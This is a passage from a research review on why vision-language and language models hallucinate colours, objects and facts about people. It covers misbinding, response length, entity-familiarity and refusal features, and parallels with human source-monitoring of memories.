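Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, looked for the source of such expectations inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each layer of the language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately and which earlier research links to stored facts. Guo and colleagues measured how far each part pushed the logits towards the right answer on 50 POPE questions. Attention pushed mildly towards the right answer whether the model was right (+1.2) or wrong (+0.8). The feed-forward parts of layers 16 to 22 pushed strongly towards the right answer when the model was right (+8.4)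 and towards the wrong one when it was wrong (−3.5).

Only 10 of the 50 answers were wrong, and all the questions were about objects. Any wrong answer must have a source somewhere in the model, so the main finding is that the push towards it comes from the feed-forward layers. Guo and colleagues interpret this push as a language prior, but a feed-forward layer that misread a visual signal could produce the same results. Weakening the feed-forward output also had only a modest effect. It reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object from 49.8 to 46.6 per cent, and the share of real objects mentioned from 80.6 to 78.7 per cent.

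Lietzow and colleagues, by contrast, found that feed-forward layers mattered much less than attention heads. The two results may be compatible, because one concerns errors about objects and the other correct answers about usual colours. Still, it seems too early to attribute the influence of expectation to any one part of the model.

### Weak visual signals

In the hydrant example, expectation causes an error only because the picture is dim. Small objects offer a way to test this. *Understanding Visual Detail Hallucinations of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary objects with small ones, whose bounding boxes cover less than 1,024 pixels (about 32 by 32). All eleven models, including GPT-4o, scored lower on the colours of small objects, by 9 to 26 percentage points. Each score is based on only 100 questions, so the size of each gap is only approximate.

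When the evidence was poor, the kind of error a model made depended on its response bias, or its tendency to answer yes or no. GPT-4o accepted 80 per cent of true colours for ordinary objects but only 42 per cent for small ones, where it mostly answered no. Its false-alarm rate rose only from 10 to 16 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept answering yes, and its false-alarm rate rose from 46 to 60 per cent.

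A model can also answer "no" without having found the object at all. When the researchers had Qwen-VL-Max locate each object before judging its colour, more than 40 per cent of its answers were that it couldn't detect the object. Without that step, it had answered "no" to 95 per cent of those questions.

Doubling the size of the image helped Qwen2-VL find small objects and judge their positions (from 64.5 to 70 per cent correct). Across a range of sizes, enlargement had no clear effect on how well it judged colours, although a test of 100 questions could easily miss a small improvement. Enlarging an image adds no information but spreads each object over more patches, so too few patches may explain some of the position errors but not the colour errors.

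### A direct test on colours, materials and states

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, argue that expectation is the wrong explanation for attribute errors. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B yes-or-no questions about the colours, materials and states of objects in photographs. In 3,597 of these questions, the attribute was absent, which gives 10,791 answers across the three models. For each question they calculated two scores:

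$$\delta_{\text{vis}} = \text{logit}(\text{yes} \mid \text{image}) - \text{logit}(\text{no} \mid \text{image})$$

$$\delta_{\text{prior}} = \text{logit}(\text{yes} \mid \text{blank}) - \text{logit}(\text{no} \mid \text{blank})$$

The blank image is plain grey. Zhang and colleagues call $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ the visual signal and $\delta_{\text{prior}}$ the language prior. The visual signal had a rank correlation of 0.755 to 0.835 with false alarms, compared with only 0.066 to 0.177 for the language prior. A classifier that used only the language prior was right 58.5 to 59.0 per cent of the time, while always picking the more common outcome was right 57.9 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the language prior does not drive these errors.

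The correlations don't support that conclusion. A model answers yes whenever $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ is above zero, and when the attribute is absent, "yes" is the error. The sign of the "visual signal" therefore settles by definition whether there is an error. If a score separates two outcomes perfectly, its rank correlation with them depends only on how common each outcome is:

$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

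Here $p$ is the false-alarm rate. Across all the absent-attribute questions, the three models' rates work out at 25.5, 26.0 and 36.7 per cent. The formula gives 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, exactly the correlations in the paper. These correlations would be the same whatever caused the errors.

The name "visual signal" is also misleading. Zhang and colleagues compared the prior with a score calculated with the image present, but that score includes the prior, as the paper's own version of Bayes' rule shows.

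The classifier result has a different problem. The classifier seems to have been predicting the correct answer, not the model's errors, because its baseline of 57.9 per cent is the share of all 6,212 questions that asked about an absent attribute. On those questions alone, always predicting "no error" would be right 63 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Two further results are circular in the same way as the correlations. In 278 cases, the model answered yes to the blank picture and no to the real one. None of these was an error, but that was guaranteed because no was the right answer. The paper's best predictor of errors on each material word is the average of $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ relative to its spread, which largely determines how often the score is above zero.

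Other results still hold, and one of them supports expectation as an explanation. Colour words that scored higher on average on the blank picture also had more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.42 across 49 words. For materials, the correlation was 0.03.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a correction that they call calibration, which subtracts a multiple of $\delta_{\text{prior}}$ from $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ before the model decides. These are the false-alarm rates before and after, in per cent:

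| | Colour | State | Material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8 → 22.2 | 25.9 → 18.9 | 15.7 → 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6 → 15.4 | 25.7 → 19.6 | 19.5 → 19.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2 → 29.8 | 32.5 → 32.5 | 25.8 → 18.6 |

The colour column shows that the models accepted fewer false colours, but also fewer true ones. Qwen's hit rate on colour fell from 84 to 72 per cent, and its sensitivity ($d'$) fell slightly, from 1.41 to 1.34. The other two models show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues attribute colour and state errors to where the threshold lies, which seems right for colour. If misleading expectations about particular colours were the main problem, subtracting them should have improved sensitivity. Instead, it made the models less likely to say yes. Expectation probably plays some part in colour errors, but a general tendency to say yes on weak evidence looks more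 important.

Calibration didn't reduce material errors in Qwen or InternVL. It did in LLaVA, but LLaVA's miss rate rose by 7 points. Some answers were wrongly counted as errors. Of the 20 times Qwen wrongly accepted "steel", 18 involved things that did look metallic, and leaving those out cuts the false-alarm rate for steel from 45.5 to 4.5 per cent. The same check didn't change the rates for rubber (44.4 per cent), paper (41.9) or leather (26.0).

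To test whether the model had the information it needed, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen's internal state at layer 28 of 36. The classifier lowered false alarms on materials by 10.8 points but raised misses by 5.6 points. Together, these changes raised $d'$ from about 1.56 to 2.05, a gain in sensitivity that calibration never produced. The classifier learned from the correct answers, so it may have picked up regularities in the dataset. But the result suggests that some information about material reaches layer 28 and that the last eight layers fail to turn it into the right answer, in which case the weakness isn't in the picture or the encoder.

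Retraining a small part of the image encoder for one material word at a time also reduced the average false-alarm rate on six words from 38.1 to 23.9 per cent, though the real improvement may be smaller. For steel, it removed about 10 of the 20 false alarms, but only two of the 20 were real errors, so at least eight of the changes replaced a reasonable answer.

A model can also decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen abstain on the material words for which its scores were least reliable. Declining 14.2 per cent of the questions lowered the false-alarm rate from 15.7 to 10.2 per cent, whereas skipping the same number at random would have lowered it to about 13.5 per cent at best. Lowering it to 4.8 per cent required declining 45.5 per cent of the questions. Abstaining doesn't help the model recognise rubber, but it is the honest response when the signal is not enough to determine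 the answer. It requires knowing in advance which words are unreliable.

### Misbinding

A model can also read a colour correctly and give it to the wrong object, as people sometimes do. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 9,580 questions about 524 pictures, each showing three to six things of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people in coloured tops. The questions take four forms. For cars, they ask what colour the leftmost car is, where the red car is, what colour car is to the right of the red one, or whether the middle car is red. A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it matches another object in the group.

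By this count, the five open models misbound on 14 to 34 per cent of all questions, Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9 per cent and Gemini-3.5-Flash on 6 per cent. Misbinding made up 75 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's errors and 29 per cent of Gemini's. A test that only checked whether the colour appeared somewhere in the picture would miss all the misbinding errors.

The count also includes coincidences. If a model misreads a dark blue car as black, and another car in the row happens to be black, the mistake looks like misbinding. Xu and colleagues report that about 81 per cent of the misplaced colours came from an immediate neighbour, and they take this as a sign that neighbouring objects compete. But three-quarters of the groups had only three members, and choosing another member at random would pick a neighbour about 60 per cent of the time. Some questions also make the error more likely. A model that answered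 "red" when asked about the car to the right of the red car might have repeated a word from the question. Neighbours are still overrepresented, but by less than the 81 per cent figure suggests.

A better check is to crop the picture to the object in question, so that there is little or nothing left of its neighbours. Xu and colleagues did this for 4,261 questions. The table gives the misbinding rates in per cent:

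| | Full picture | Cropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3 | 15.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2 | 9.0 |

Cropping removes the neighbouring car, so a model can hardly copy its colour. The cropped column therefore gives a rough estimate of how often ordinary colour errors match a neighbour by chance. By that estimate, about half of the misbinding in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM-V was genuine, and little or none of it in InternVL3. These figures may understate genuine misbinding, because cropping also changes the question and the scale of the object, which may have caused new colour errors. The two commercial models did slightly worse on the cropped images.

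Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests the same. When they told InternVL3 to list every object and its colour from left to right before answering, its misbinding rate across all the questions fell from 14.0 to 9.7 per cent. MiniCPM-V's fell from 19.0 to 15.5 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 couldn't handle the longer instructions, and its accuracy fell by 23 points.

### Length

Long descriptions contain more errors partly because they contain more claims. If each claim had a 5 per cent chance of being false, 23 per cent of descriptions with five claims would have at least one error, compared with 64 per cent of those with twenty. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that descriptions of chest X-rays with errors averaged 1,297 characters, while those without averaged 402. That difference would be unsurprising even if the models were as reliable at the end of a description as at the start.

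In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 describe 500 COCO photographs, and recorded where real and invented objects appeared in each description. The invented objects tended to come later.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the length of the reply causes the errors. In one experiment, they cropped each picture to a central square of about a third of its area, leaving less to describe. In another, they included two sentences about the picture in the request and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the reply. If errors only built up with length, the opening sentences should have contained no more of them than before. To rule out the longer request as the cause, they kept the request at four sentences and replaced filler with one or two sentences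 of description. The invented objects moved earlier with each sentence of description.

They attribute this to context. The model has to continue without repeating what is already in the text, and when it runs out of things it has recognised, it invents more. That seems plausible, but weak visual evidence could explain much of the same pattern. A description normally starts with the largest and clearest objects, so the ones left for the end are harder to see. A request for "other details" asks the model to describe those harder objects.

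The models' attention patterns are consistent with either account. LLaVA-1.5's attention was concentrated on one region of the picture when it named a real object and scattered when it invented one. Zheng and colleagues used this difference to detect invented objects. They added "There is also" to a finished description, which usually makes the model invent an object, and compared the attention pattern for that object with the patterns for the objects named earlier. Given one real and one invented object, the detector would rank them correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent when using only their position in the text.

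When a model was given five different requests about the same picture, about 70 per cent of the objects it invented appeared in more than one reply. A slow accumulation of random errors wouldn't produce this repetition, but expectations about what belongs in such a scene might.

Context could also matter because an early mistake in a description might lead to later ones. These experiments don't test that, because the sentences Zheng and colleagues added were true. The context tests also used only 50 pictures, and Zheng and colleagues note that their work addresses invented objects, not errors in attributes or relations. The experiments don't show that a model starts adding adjectives when it has run out of objects to name, though that would be plausible.

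Training can also weaken the link between length and errors. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, a version of LLaVA-NeXT with extra preference tuning made fewer errors at 80 per cent of its maximum length than the original did at 40 per cent. Accumulated context therefore explains invented objects better than length does, but it is still unclear which better explains invented details.

### Which explanation fits which detail

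Colour has by far the most evidence, and no single explanation covers it. The answer depends on how clear the object is and what is next to it. For other kinds of detail, the best available explanation often rests on one study:

| Detail | Best-supported explanation | How good is the evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour of a clear, isolated object | Confusion between similar shades | Good for open 7B models |
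| Colour of a small or unclear object | A weak signal, plus response bias and some expectation | Fair |
| Colour of one object among several alike | Misbinding in some models, ordinary colour error in others | Fair |
| Material | Information that the last layers fail to use | One model |
| State | A threshold that is too low | Two of three models |
| Position | A weak signal, for small objects | One study |
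| Number | Expectation | A single example |
| Action | None | Untested in these studies |

MiniGPT-4 described a "small, white, and blue turboprop airplane" on the runway, and the colours and the location probably need different explanations. Nobody could make out the colours in the picture, so the model may well have supplied them from expectation. Giving it a blank picture and the same sentence up to "small" would show how likely it was to write "white" anyway. To test the location, one could erase the larger aeroplane and ask for a new description. If the model still put the small aeroplane on the runway, it couldn't have taken the location from the larger one.

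## Why does a familiar name draw out facts the model lacks?

Models credit real people with papers they didn't write and titles they never won, even in answer to text-only questions, where a weak visual signal can't be the cause. Text-only questions also let researchers test more directly how a model chooses between answering and declining, which the image experiments mostly did not test. Researchers can alter a model's internal state while it processes a name and see whether it answers or declines.

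### A default refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the best-known account, which concerns the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. They then traced how features strengthen or weaken one another.

One test name, Michael Batkin, was unfamiliar to Haiku. When Haiku only had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it was sorry but could find no definitive record of him.

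The chat format seems to activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. "Unknown name" features, which appear to be on by default for any name, also push the model to refuse. The word "sport" activates features that push the model towards naming a sport. For Batkin, the push to refuse is stronger. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

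The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Boosting the "known" features made Haiku say that Batkin played a sport, such as chess. Suppressing them when Haiku was asked about Jordan sometimes made it answer with words like "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which the researchers took to mean that they had found only part of the mechanism.

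Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, falls between Jordan and Batkin. When asked to name one of his papers, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous in his field, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it, so the answer is a partial confabulation. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

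Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a Karpathy paper. When they activated the features for Batson, Haiku made up an answer.

These interventions are good evidence that recognising Karpathy's name allowed Haiku to answer, but weaker evidence that Haiku lacked the right fact. Karpathy has co-written many papers, and Haiku might have named one if the request had been worded differently. Anthropic also says that in such cases the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, which is slightly too strong. Haiku evidently connected Karpathy with deep learning, since it would otherwise have been unlikely to pick that paper.

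### Steering recognition

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They then analyzed the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. One direction was active almost only for entities the model knew, such as *12 Angry Men*, and another was active for unknown ones, such as "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan".

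To steer the model, they added one of these directions to its internal state:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, $d$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The researchers chose a push about twice the size of the state.

In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

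The directions came from the base model, before any chat training, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have used a signal that was already there.

Recognition also affects retrieval. Some attention heads carry facts from the name to the place where the model writes its answer, and Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads paid more attention to known names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced that attention even for known names. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single neurons in Qwen2.5 that each respond to one entity. Suppressing such a neuron made the model much worse at retrieving facts about that entity, though it still wrote fluently. So recognition helps the model retrieve facts it has, but doesn't guarantee that it has any particular fact.

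Ferrando and colleagues left out many of the cases that matter most for partial confabulation. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded entities about which it got only one fact right. The "known" group may still include entities the model knows only partly, but the study doesn't compare the facts a model has about an entity with the ones it lacks.

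### Recognised, but with invented achievements

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, comes closer to this comparison. The study asked four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, to say in one sentence who various athletes were. Of these, 42 were famous, 42 were real but obscure, and 42 were invented. Before the model wrote a word, its internal activity already separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Accurate descriptions were much rarer:

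| Model size | Famous athletes described correctly, strict standard (of 42) | Lenient standard (of 42) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

The lenient standard is probably fairer, because the strict one also failed some answers that the length limit had cut off. Under either standard, a model that recognized nearly every name got most of the descriptions wrong. When the small models failed, they had usually identified the person correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

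The four models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 attempts, although two-thirds of those attempts concerned obscure or invented athletes. Suppressed refusal therefore can't explain Lewandowski's championship, because these models had almost no tendency to refuse. This result and Haiku's pickleball answer suggest that a model invents a plausible fact unless training has taught it to decline. In models with that training, a familiar name can switch the refusal off.

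### Newer models

A follow-up, Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), tested steering on Gemma-4-12B, the only one of twelve models that declined to answer questions without steering. Pushing its internal state away from familiarity raised refusals on well-known Polish names from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing it towards familiarity lowered refusals on unknown names from 73 per cent to zero, a much larger effect than the "known" direction had in Gemma 2. Even without steering, most of the famous athletes that Gemma-4 declined to describe had weaker internal familiarity.

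Other experiments suggest that the switch controls less than these figures imply. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on questions it would have answered wrongly. Most replies then opened like a refusal, but only about a third ended as one, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without steering, worked just as well. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The steering direction seems to control how the reply starts and to have little effect on the knowledge behind it.

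Qwen's own refusals also had little to do with whether it knew the answer. All 147 came on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, it never declined and was wrong about two-thirds of the time. When asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner.

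Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the source of such failures in ten models of 3B to 14B parameters. They measured each model's preference just before it began its reply:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The first term is the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer, and the second is the highest among tokens that begin an expression of doubt, such as "Unsure". A positive $\Delta$ means the model favours answering over expressing doubt. On average, $\Delta$ was positive for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Components in earlier layers raised $\Delta$, and those in later layers lowered it, though often not by enough.

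This looks almost like the reverse of Haiku's default refusal. The two findings may be compatible, because the models had different training and Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary how familiar a name was. Their questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Still, some chat models may not refuse by default.

For the commercial models of late 2026, there is evidence about how often they recognise names, but little about how recognition affects the rest of their answers. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of invented names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for about 5 per cent. Sonnet also matched 66 per cent of slightly altered names to the real person, although that may often be a sensible reading of a misspelling. Asking a model which names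 it knows isn't a reliable check either. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) found that a model's answers correlate more closely with general fame than with the facts it can state.

### Where the invented detail comes from

Recognition may explain why a model answers, but it doesn't explain how the model comes up with a particular paper or country. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suggest that some kinds of fact are easy to invent because the model can get from subject to answer by a simple formula. For a relation such as the country a landmark is in, the formula is

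$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

The vector $s$ represents the landmark inside the model, and $\hat{o}$ is the predicted representation of its country. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every landmark. The formula gives a result for any input, including the name of a landmark that doesn't exist, and that result may well be close to the model's representations of real countries.

To measure how well the formula fits a relation, Lu and colleagues estimated $W$ and $b$ from three-quarters of a set of real examples. They then tested the formula on the rest:

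$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of } [\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)]$$

Here $o$ is the representation of the right answer, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A high score means the formula brings the landmark's vector much closer to the right country's vector. Lu and colleagues call this property relational linearity.

They then invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models of 7B to 8B parameters about them. Because the subjects didn't exist, any specific answer counted as an invention. These are examples of wrong answers:

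| Relation | Linearity | Invented subject | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark's country | 0.94 | Tedoso Hall | United States |
| Star's constellation | 0.92 | Bolo-03459 | Scorpius |
| Company's chief executive | 0.62 | Dalete Systems | Golan Vekstein |

Models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. With only 15 relations, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.84, but finding the same pattern in all four models strengthens the evidence. Two larger models also showed the pattern, with correlations of 0.90 at 24B parameters and 0.58 at 123B. The largest model still gave an answer about 68 per cent of the time, so its size didn't make it cautious. Chat training seems to have mattered more, since the base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered about two-thirds of the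 questions and the chat version about a fifth.

Lu and colleagues accept that they have not shown a cause. They fitted the formula from outside, and the models may not use anything like it when they answer. A simpler explanation is that a model can guess a country or a constellation more easily than a chief executive, because there are only about 200 countries and 88 official constellations but an enormous number of possible chief executives. The researchers' checks suggest that linearity still plays a part, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations. A better test would weaken the relevant part of the model's computation and check whether the model stopped inventing countries while still inventing chief executives.

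The invented subjects also had unfamiliar names, so this experiment is weak evidence about Karpathy. A more relevant test used real subjects. Of 13,960 answers that didn't match the reference, 81 per cent were the right kind of thing, such as a real country for a question about a country. Such answers were more common for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. For less linear relations, models more often made up a name. One, for example, named the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father as "Salomon Menuhin". His father was called Moshe, and the model could have copied the correct surname from the question.

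Models' answers about real subjects were also correct more often for linear relations. The same structure may therefore help a model both recall a fact it has and invent one it lacks. Together with the steering results, this suggests that familiarity affects whether a model answers and the relation affects how easily it produces an answer, but these experiments don't test that combined explanation.

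### Does the same thing happen with images?

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested recognition and knowledge separately in four vision-language models of 7B to 12B parameters. They first asked whether a picture showed, for example, a pale tussock moth, and counted the moth as recognised only if the model also rejected three other names. They then asked a question whose answer wasn't in the picture. One model recognised the moth but said it was native to the East Coast of North America, although it comes from Europe and Asia.

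If the answer was wrong, the researchers asked again with the name in the question. For pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models recognised the subject but failed both times on about 37 per cent of questions. For plants and animals, the figure was 51 to 64 per cent. These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank picture.

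On a further 13 to 21 per cent of questions, the model failed at first but succeeded once it had the name, so it had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. Earlier studies that Vo and colleagues cite suggest that these models recognise a pictured subject in layers too late for them to retrieve facts in the usual way.

Signs of the two abilities also appeared at different points in the input. The model's internal state at the end of the image best predicted whether it would recognise the subject, but poorly predicted whether it would then answer correctly. That state scored 36 on the second prediction, where chance would give about 30, while the states at the end of the question scored 63.

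This is good evidence that a model can recognise what is in a picture without having the fact it needs. It isn't evidence of a refusal switch, because Vo and colleagues didn't steer the models or test what makes them decline. Their questions also concerned facts that no picture could show, whereas a model should get an aeroplane's colour from the image. Aeroplanes are familiar to any vision-language model, so a switch that responds to familiar objects, if one exists, wouldn't make the model decline when the paint is too far away to see.

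## How do people mistake what they imagined for what they saw?

People make similar errors when they remember. A witness may describe a real room accurately but add a hammer that was never there. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of such mistakes in 1981. They used the term "reality monitoring" for how people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they thought or imagined. Earlier research had already suggested that people add general knowledge to what they see and hear. Johnson recalled in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that this had left her with a question: "What keeps us from careening into a dysfunctional land of fabrication?"

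*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a broader theory that covers every kind of source. It applies when someone wonders whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it, or which friend told them a story.

### How people infer a source

The theory's central claim is that a memory has no label recording where it came from, so people infer the source from what the memory contains. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story as a voice with no pictures and may conclude that they heard it on the radio. Memories of things people saw tend to include more perceptual detail, such as colour, more information about place and time, and more emotion. Memories of things people imagined tend to include more traces of the mental effort it took to form the image.

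These are only tendencies. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, point out that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. To take invented figures, suppose that 80 per cent of someone's memories of seen objects include a colour, and 30 per cent of their memories of imagined objects do. If they have equal numbers of both, 27 per cent of the memories with a colour are of imagined objects. If they take colour as a sign that they saw the object, they will get all of those wrong, even though the rule is sensible. This is why Johnson and Mitchell say that the same mechanisms produce accurate and inaccurate source judgements.

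Most of these judgements are quick and take little thought. People can also check more slowly, by looking for other memories that bear on the question. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, which seems genuine until the person recalls that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to check this way when a mistake would have serious consequences, and less able to when they are distracted or short of time. Even the quick judgement takes longer than recognising an item. In experiments that made people respond after a set time, participants could tell old items from new ones before they could tell whether they had seen or imagined an item.

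If the theory is right, people should make more mistakes when their mental images are more like perception. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes two early experiments that support this. In 1979, Johnson, Raye and two colleagues showed people pictures two, five or eight times, and had them imagine each picture two, five or eight times. People then estimated how often they had seen each one. Those with vivid imagery were worse at separating the times they had seen a picture from the times they had imagined it.

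In 1988, Johnson, Foley and Leach had people imagine words in their own voice or in someone else's. Later, they had to pick out the words a speaker had really said. They did this better if they had imagined the words in their own voice, presumably because those memories sounded less like the real ones.

### A hammer that wasn't there

Suppose a woman sees a man break into a shed at dusk and leave with a bag. A police officer later asks her which hand the hammer was in. There was no hammer, and she tells the officer that she doesn't know. But to consider the question she has to picture the man holding one, and the hammer she pictures has a red handle. A month later, she remembers a man with a red-handled hammer. These are the cues she has to go on:

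| Cue | What she remembers | Why it misleads her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptual detail | A red handle | She imagined a particular hammer, and it had to have some colour |
| Place and time | The shed, at dusk | She placed the hammer in a scene she really saw |
| Emotion | Fear | The fear was real, but the hammer didn't cause it |
| Mental effort | Almost none | The image came to mind by itself |

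Every cue suggests that she saw the hammer. The last one may be the most important. If she had tried out several hammers before settling on a red one, she might remember doing so. Her image of the hammer was vivid and came automatically. According to *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, either of these makes people more likely to confuse imagination with perception.

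Slower checking might still catch the error, depending on the type of check. Ball, Robison and colleagues (2021) distinguish two types in *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition of Associative and Conjunction Lures*. In one, "diagnostic" monitoring, people compare the quality of a memory with what they would expect of a real one. The witness might reason that she would remember the colour of a hammer she had seen. Since she does remember a colour, this check makes her more confident in a false memory.

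In "disqualifying" monitoring, people recall something that rules the memory out. If she remembers that the man needed both arms to carry the bag, he can't have had a hammer in his hand. Remembering the officer's question doesn't rule the hammer out, because the officer might have known about a real one. But if she can't remember thinking of a hammer before that question, her memory of the red handle is no longer good evidence that she saw one.

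The witness's confidence is a poor guide to whether she saw the hammer. *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, by Sanders, Cowell and colleagues, builds on earlier work showing that when people remember an item well, they are often very confident about the wrong source. Strengthening memory for the item but not its source can increase these confident errors. If the officer kept mentioning the hammer, the witness would probably remember it better, and she might become more certain that she had seen it, even without new evidence.

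### Asking where a detail came from

In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson tested whether asking a different question could prevent such errors. According to Nuest, people looked at a picture of four people in a cluttered office and then read a text about it. One group's text was accurate, while the other's also mentioned eight objects that weren't in the picture. Half of each group then answered yes or no to whether various objects were in the picture. The other half took a source test, marking each object as coming from the picture, the text, both or neither.

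On the yes-or-no test, people who had read the misleading text reported seeing more of the suggested objects in the picture than people who had read the accurate text. This difference disappeared on the source test.

There are at least two explanations. The source question may have made people examine their memories more carefully. Or people may have known all along that an object came from the text and answered yes because they trusted the text, in which case they had no false memory to correct. Lindsay and Johnson tried to rule out the second possibility by repeating the experiment and asking people whether they remembered seeing each object. The results were the same. People could still have said yes without remembering seeing the object, but trust in the text seems less likely to explain all of the results.

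Nuest repeated the experiment for a master's thesis, with a week between the picture and the text, and concluded that the source test still prevented the errors. His figures don't really support this. They come from 99 students with especially vivid or especially weak imagery. Combining the two groups gives these percentages of objects that students placed in the picture:

| | Yes-or-no test | Source test |
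| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested objects, after the misleading text | 33 | 17 |
| The same objects, after the accurate text | 21 | 11 |
| Objects found only in the picture, after the misleading text | 43 | 27 |

The misleading text increased false claims by about half on both tests, and Nuest's statistical analysis found no sign that it had less effect on the source test. The source test halved false claims, but it also made students miss more of the real objects. Among students who had read the misleading text, the rates at which they said they had seen real and suggested objects differed by about ten percentage points on either test. So the source question seems to have made students more cautious (a change in response bias) without making them much better at telling what they had seen (their sensitivity).

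The scoring may also have made the source test look better than it was. As Nuest describes it, only the answer "picture" counted as placing an object in the picture. A student who answered "both" for a suggested object was also claiming to have seen it, but wouldn't have counted as misled. The delay was also less demanding than it sounds, because students took the test straight after reading the text and had only minutes to forget where the suggested objects came from.

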